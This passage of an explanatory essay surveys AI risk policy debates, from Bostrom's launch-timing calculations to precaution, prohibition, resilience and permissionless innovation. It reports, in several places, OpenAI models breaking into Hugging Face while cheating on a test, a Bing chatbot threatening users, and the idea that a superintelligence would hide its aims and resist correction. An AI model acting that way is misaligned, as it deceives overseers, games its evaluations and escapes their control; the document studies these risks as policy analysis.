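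This pattern holds under other assumptions, though the length of the delay changes. If people discount the future by 3% a year, centuries of extra life count for less, and the delay in this example rises to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the delay falls to 6.7 years.

In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research will speed up once developers have a finished system to study. Months of work on that system might then achieve more than years of work on weaker ones. On that assumption, the best plan is often to pause for some months or a few years once the system exists, and sometimes to hurry to reach that stage. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

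Safety tests turn the plan into something closer to Arrow and Fisher's, because people no longer fix a launch date in advance. They launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Bostrom assumes fairly crude tests, which a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe passes 80% of the time. If someone thought a system was equally likely to have a 10% or a 20% risk, one pass would raise their confidence that the risk was 10% from 50% to only 53%. Even good tests are useless if the people in charge have already decided to launch regardless of the results.

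### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could be worse than none. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. Work could move to less careful companies or countries, or, if the rules exempted national security, into military programmes with less public oversight. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that AI advanced more suddenly and dangerously once the pause ended. A temporary pause could also become a permanent ban, perhaps enforced by a government that had acquired alarming powers for that purpose.

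Bostrom thinks the least risky kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its own lead. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But Bostrom estimates that current leads are a few months at most, and OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 each lasted about two weeks or less. A government moratorium could last longer but could fail in more ways. For two countries that are nearly level, Bostrom suggests a short joint halt to large training runs, with inspectors to check that the biggest computing centres are idle.

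Bostrom lists these failures without estimating how likely they are, so they are reasons to design a pause carefully but only weak evidence against having one. Some, such as governments militarising AI, could also happen without a pause. Bostrom accepts that even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause might bring more money for safety research.

### The replies to Bostrom

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom's own earlier work had done much to establish. A small change to the first calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose people also count 100,000 years of future human life for each person alive today, which would be lost only if everyone died. That is about 1,250 later generations of the same size, each living for 80 years. The condition becomes

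(1 − x) × 101,400 > 100,040

and the acceptable risk drops from 97% to 1.3%. It would be higher if superintelligence also improved the lives of those future people, as Jones's results suggest. But humanity could still collect most of that improvement after a longer and safer wait.

Bostrom has replied to critics that the paper's title limits it to existing people, and that this view may be one part of a more complete ethics. Some of his earlier papers took the other perspective, and philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't fully accept. He also argues that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on the distant future. Critics answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether humanity ends.

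Häggström calls the restriction a "motte-and-bailey", a tactic in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim here would be that the world should hurry, and the modest one that a particular ethical view implies that it should. Bostrom does say that the analysis doesn't support any policy by itself, so the accusation seems unfair to the paper's text. But the surgery comparison and the slogan are much easier to repeat than their conditions.

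Even people who care only about the living may not want what the formula recommends. Häggström expects that most people would think it crazy to accept a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand years of life. Bostrom thinks the effects of love for other people roughly cancel out, since an old person may want a delay for a grandchild's sake while a young person may want to hurry for a parent's. But his argument covers only relatives who are already alive, and doesn't account for people who want humanity to continue.

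Another objection is that Bostrom assumes the medical gains. Nobody has shown that a superintelligence could keep people at the health of a 20-year-old, and new treatments need years of trials. But even a ten-year delay between the launch and rejuvenation would lower the acceptable risk only from 97% to 96%. Doubt about whether rejuvenation would arrive at all matters more, but it has to be strong to lower the acceptable risk much. If a safe launch had a 10% chance of bringing 1,400 years of life and otherwise changed nothing, the acceptable risk would still be 77%. At a 1% chance, it would be 25%. The assumed gain is so large that it dominates the calculation even when it is unlikely, which is a good reason to distrust the result.

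People might also gain longer lives without superintelligence. Some critics complained that Bostrom treats this as a side case, although it would remove much of the reason to hurry. Bostrom agrees that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch. Governments could therefore fund research on ageing partly so that fewer people would die during a long delay.

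The formula also gives a single best launch date, but the best date depends on how long a person expects to live. With a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, someone who expects to live ten more years should want a launch within about four months, while someone who expects to live 60 more should want to wait nearly 13 years. Bostrom discusses this conflict and leans towards favouring the old, the sick and the poor, who have the least to lose and the least time to wait.

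Nobody has the authority to decide when superintelligence should be built. Bostrom concedes that no one controls the timing and that attempts to change it could backfire. Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence, and he worries that company leaders such as Dario Amodei will read the paper as encouragement to go ahead without that agreement. No institution today could organise such a vote or enforce its result.

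## Precaution, resilience or prohibition: the main positions

Because nobody can ask the whole world to consent to a new AI system, governments face the narrower question of whether its developer must show that it is safe or its critics must show that it is dangerous. Lawyers and philosophers have debated similar questions about chemicals, reactors and crops for decades, mostly in arguments about the precautionary principle.

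### The precautionary principle

In its weak form, the precautionary principle means that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. Governments accepted this in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing not to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage merely because scientists weren't certain. Under the strong form, nobody may do something that might be harmful until they have shown that it is safe. A group of environmentalists, scientists and officials took roughly this position in the 1998 Wingspread Statement, which put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

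Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objected that the strong form gives no guidance because it forbids every option, including inaction. Suppose a regulator holds back an AI model that finds software flaws. Fewer criminals can use it, but hospitals can't use it to repair their own systems either, and some may suffer attacks they could have prevented. A regulator who followed the strong form consistently could neither release the model nor withhold it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind and forget the side effects of regulation. Germany's nuclear exit is a good example, since Fukushima drew far more attention than the smoke from coal plants.

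Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replied that putting the burden of proving safety on firms makes them research the risks of their products. This matters for AI, where companies hold much of the evidence. But regulators would still have to decide what to do when the research is inconclusive, as Anthropic's biology tests were.

A more promising reply is to keep the principle for dangers that nobody could recover from. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, reserve it for harm that can spread through a whole system and end in ruin, such as human extinction. For local harm, they are content with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They treat ruin differently partly because proof of it arrives too late to be useful, and partly because small risks accumulate when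 people keep taking them. If p is the chance of ruin each time, the chance of ruin somewhere in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 in 10,000, that comes to 63% after 10,000 attempts and more than 99% after 50,000.

But p may not stay the same. If the first attempt carries a 1% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total never reaches 2%. The argument from repetition is weaker for a technology that becomes safer with practice, and nobody knows whether AI is one. Taleb and colleagues also treat ruin as infinitely bad, so no benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. Sunstein's objection applies here too, because a ban on AI also carries a tiny chance of ruin. For example, it might leave people without a tool that could have stopped an engineered pandemic.

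The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed an even narrower version, which Steel discusses in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. It calls for precaution when nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe and imposes very little burden, and every alternative might be catastrophic. Hardly anyone would reject this version, but few real policies meet all four conditions. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would impose a heavy burden and might fail, while a duty to publish safety policies would impose little burden but is far from sure to prevent anything. Steel thinks the solution is proportionality, or matching the precaution to the danger, though he adds that its supporters have left the idea vague.

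People who agree to be cautious can still disagree about what caution requires. Steel mentions choosing the option with the least bad worst case and minimising regret as rival readings of the precautionary principle. Suppose building an AI system is worth 100 if it is safe and −60 if it is dangerous, and banning it is worth 0 either way. The first rule favours a ban, but the second favours building the system, because a needless ban would forgo 100 and a mistaken launch would lose only 60. If the dangerous outcome is worth −1,000 instead, both rules favour a ban.

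*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that, under the precautionary principle, international law could in theory require states to regulate AI because scientists haven't settled whether it threatens human existence.

### Prohibition

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want governments to stop the development of superintelligence by treaty. Aircraft and reactors became safer because engineers fixed the designs after some of them failed. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with the wrong aims would be able to stop anyone from correcting it, so developers would have no chance to learn from the first serious failure. Developers can practise on weaker systems, but a method that controls those may not work on the first system able to overpower humanity. Developers also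 can't read a model's aims from its code, because those aims come out of training.

The incidents of 2026 give this argument some support. OpenAI discovered the flaw in its September safety case only when the model reached the live internet. It could then fix the flaw, a second chance that Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect with a superintelligence. But the flaw also appeared in a weaker system, in time to be fixed. The main disagreement is over whether such lessons will carry over to much more capable systems, and no experiment on today's models can fully settle it.

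Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the case for doom to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either is false, which could happen in four ways. Technical barriers might stop AI from becoming that powerful, or governments might ban the research. If neither happens, powerful systems might have harmless aims, or people might be able to detect and disable the dangerous ones. AI destroys humanity only if all four safeguards fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the ones before it have failed, the risk is about 6%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is about 66%. Being nearly certain of doom therefore requires great confidence that each of the four will fail. But many people would consider even a 6% risk high enough to justify a ban, so Yudkowsky and Soares could be right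 to call for one even if the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is wrong.

The treaty Yudkowsky and Soares propose would be very hard to enforce. They would put advanced chips under international monitoring, perhaps wherever more than eight of the best 2024 chips are grouped together, and would accept military strikes on data centres that broke the rules. The treaty would also have to work for decades while AI became cheaper to build. Sytsma points out in RAND's study of falling costs that controls can weaken even when the policy stays the same. If the cost of copying an ability halves every year, a control that makes copying ten times as expensive delays a would-be copier by a little over three years, and one that makes it a hundred times as expensive causes a delay of between six and seven. Yudkowsky and Soares would also outlaw research into more efficient AI methods,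 which might slow the fall in costs but would require governments to police research as well as chips.

### Conditional precaution

People who are less sure of the danger can prepare now and tighten the rules as evidence comes in. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that past American leaders could see many of the trends behind a coming crisis but mostly failed to plan for the hardest outcomes. They want officials, whether optimistic or pessimistic about AI, to be ready to change course. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) propose a blueprint that matches possible conditions, such as a model gaining a particular ability, with suitable responses.

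This position has the same logic as a company's if-then commitment. OpenAI limited Astra before Astra had done any known harm, which is the best evidence that the position can work. The best evidence against it is that Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause.

A law could make such promises harder to abandon, but it couldn't guarantee that the danger would become apparent in time. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that a superintelligence pursuing its own aims has every reason to hide them. Conditional precaution is therefore better suited to biological weapons and hacking, where testers can measure a model's abilities fairly directly, than to loss of control.

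### Resilience

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should concentrate on resilience. They compare AI to electricity. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station opened, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. AI models may improve quickly, but companies have to build products around them and people have to change their habits. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic effects to take decades, which would leave time to adapt.

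Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI a "speculative risk", meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, though further research might settle the question. The asteroid 2024 YR4 posed a risk of this kind until astronomers measured its path. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a government should restrict people's freedom because of a speculative risk, especially since restrictions can make society more fragile. If only a few companies may build powerful models, thousands of applications will share the same hidden faults, and a single theft of weights could defeat the whole policy. Safeguards inside a model also lack context. A model that writes a persuasive email has no way to detect whether the user is a salesman or a fraudster. Email filters can catch a fraudulent email whoever wrote it, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences there.

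The economic part of this argument has held up well so far. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts it but thinks the dangers of AI justify "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies may sell. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers don't have to wait for slow adoption. Their case for resilience against misuse depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. They point out that software has long found flaws at a scale no person could match, and that defenders made good use of it because they had better access to their own systems. Project Glasswing is a harder test because Mythos Preview found flaws much faster than open-source maintainers could patch them, so finding a flaw first didn't always protect anyone.

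The break-in at Hugging Face is a more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's position. They expected risks to come mainly from using AI rather than developing it, and thought that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail early tests long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. OpenAI's models broke in during a test, while trying to cheat on it. Slow adoption therefore offers less protection than Narayanan and Kapoor supposed, though the break-in doesn't make superintelligence likely.

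Resilience also needs competent governments. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, described society's preparedness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track". His later essay with Kapoor is more pessimistic and attributes the lack of progress partly to a US government that struggles to pass laws, fund programmes and coordinate its agencies. Such a government may find a ban attractive because the president can order one alone.

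Two RAND studies offer some support for resilience, but people who favour stricter measures can cite them too. Sytsma recommends using the time gained through export controls to protect the things people need to turn an AI ability into harm. Someone with perfect instructions for making a virus still needs materials and equipment, which may stay scarce after the models are widely available. This works less well for hacking, which takes little more than a computer and an internet connection. The recommendation also assumes that governments use export controls to gain this time, so it supports restricting access for a while as well as preparing for when that fails.

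Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little slack for correcting mistakes. When companies put AI agents into such systems, some failures will spread before anyone understands them. This is part of Jackson's case that a careful country could overtake one that started sooner. The advantage grows if accidents spread easily between companies or countries. But Jackson deliberately studies futures between great abundance and human extinction. Anyone who thinks a single accident could be fatal can use the same theory to argue against building the system at all.

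### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst now at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, wants people to be free to experiment with new technologies by default. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argues that policies designed around worst-case scenarios prevent the best outcomes. He thinks society should allow an invention unless someone can make a compelling case that it will do serious harm, and should deal with problems as they arise through lawsuits, existing consumer law and competition.

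The internet is his best example. In the 1990s the United States let people start online services without asking permission, and American companies came to dominate the industry. But they also had a huge home market and plenty of venture capital, so light regulation may explain only part of their success. Encryption is a clearer case of a mistaken precaution. As Kapoor and Narayanan recount, the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Officials feared it would help criminals. After court rulings and policy changes lifted the restrictions, encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

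Remedies after the fact work badly for very large harms. Suppose a company worth $500 billion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $5 billion. Lawsuits would give it only a twentieth of the incentive it should have to prevent the damage. Victims might also struggle to prove which model caused the damage, and nobody could sue after an extinction. Thierer would accept precautions against a catastrophe that is both probable and imminent, but a danger from AI might not meet that standard until it was too late to do much about it.

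### How much evidence a rule needs

The argument over how much evidence of risk AI laws should require became heated in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, a broad safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed. Several members of Congress had urged the veto because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models caused mass casualties. That September, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence. They worried that a major law based on a poor understanding of the danger could do more harm than good.

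Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of proof can prevent the evidence needed to meet it from emerging. Companies decide what to publish, and Microsoft never released a public report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Lawyers commonly advise engineers not to write down safety concerns, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Researchers tend to study what they can measure, so they may neglect harms that are hard to measure or have never happened.

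Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of rule. "Substantive" rules limit what developers may do with AI, for example by banning a use. "Process" rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register large models or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but consider it a reason to pass a process rule, which produces evidence and has few drawbacks. They list 15 such measures. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine by February 2025, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government AI institute. California has since added several in SB 53.

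Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's old demands for more research on smoking. This is the weakest part of their case. By 1965, the date of one statement they quote, the US surgeon general had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, and nobody has comparable evidence of an AI catastrophe. They object more convincingly that five of the 17 people who signed the 2024 article had company ties that it didn't list. These undisclosed ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong.

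The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also want more transparency, an early-warning system and perhaps a register of capable models. But they don't specify how high the standard of proof should be, and a single standard for every rule would be a mistake. In the first section's example, a precaution was worth its cost once the chance of catastrophe passed 0.8%. A government that waited until catastrophe was more likely than not would act only at a probability about 60 times as high. Process rules can fail too, as SB 53 did with the break-in at Hugging Face.

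### Where the positions differ

Much of the disagreement is about facts, as the table shows.

| Position | How fast the danger could arrive | Could people recover from the first serious failure? | Expected warning | Who has to prove their case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibition | Perhaps very suddenly | Not if the system is superintelligent | Perhaps none | Developers |
| Conditional precaution | Nobody knows | Perhaps not | Enough, if people test for it | Critics before a model crosses a threshold, developers afterwards |
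| Resilience | Over decades for most effects, sooner for misuse | Usually, with preparation | Many smaller failures | Whoever wants to restrict AI |
| Permissionless innovation | Gradually | Usually, through courts and markets | Actual harm | Whoever wants to restrict AI |

New evidence could change some of these views. If capable AI agents kept escaping from tests and did more damage each time, it would be harder to argue that society has decades to adapt. The case for prohibition would weaken if several generations of much more capable models passed without such an incident, though Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a clever system would wait.

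Evidence won't settle the disagreements about values. Narayanan and Kapoor think a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They also fear the concentration of power that strict control of AI would require. Someone who favours prohibition can also appeal to freedom, since a company that takes a 5% risk of killing everyone hasn't asked their permission. People who give great weight to future generations will accept greater sacrifices for precaution than those who care mainly about patients waiting for a cure today.

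Several measures have support from more than one camp. Casper and colleagues, Bommasani and colleagues, and Narayanan and Kapoor all want developers to disclose more and want some system for reporting harm. Casper and colleagues and Narayanan and Kapoor also want protection for whistleblowers. Thierer would probably prefer most of the reporting to be voluntary. Better software security and checks on orders for synthetic DNA would help whether or not AI proves unusually dangerous, and neither limits what an AI company may release. The camps disagree about other measures, such as encouraging open models. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour this because open models give more defenders access to AI, though they acknowledge that it could make a superintelligence harder to control. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the idea, and they would consider the other measures far too weak to stop a superintelligence.
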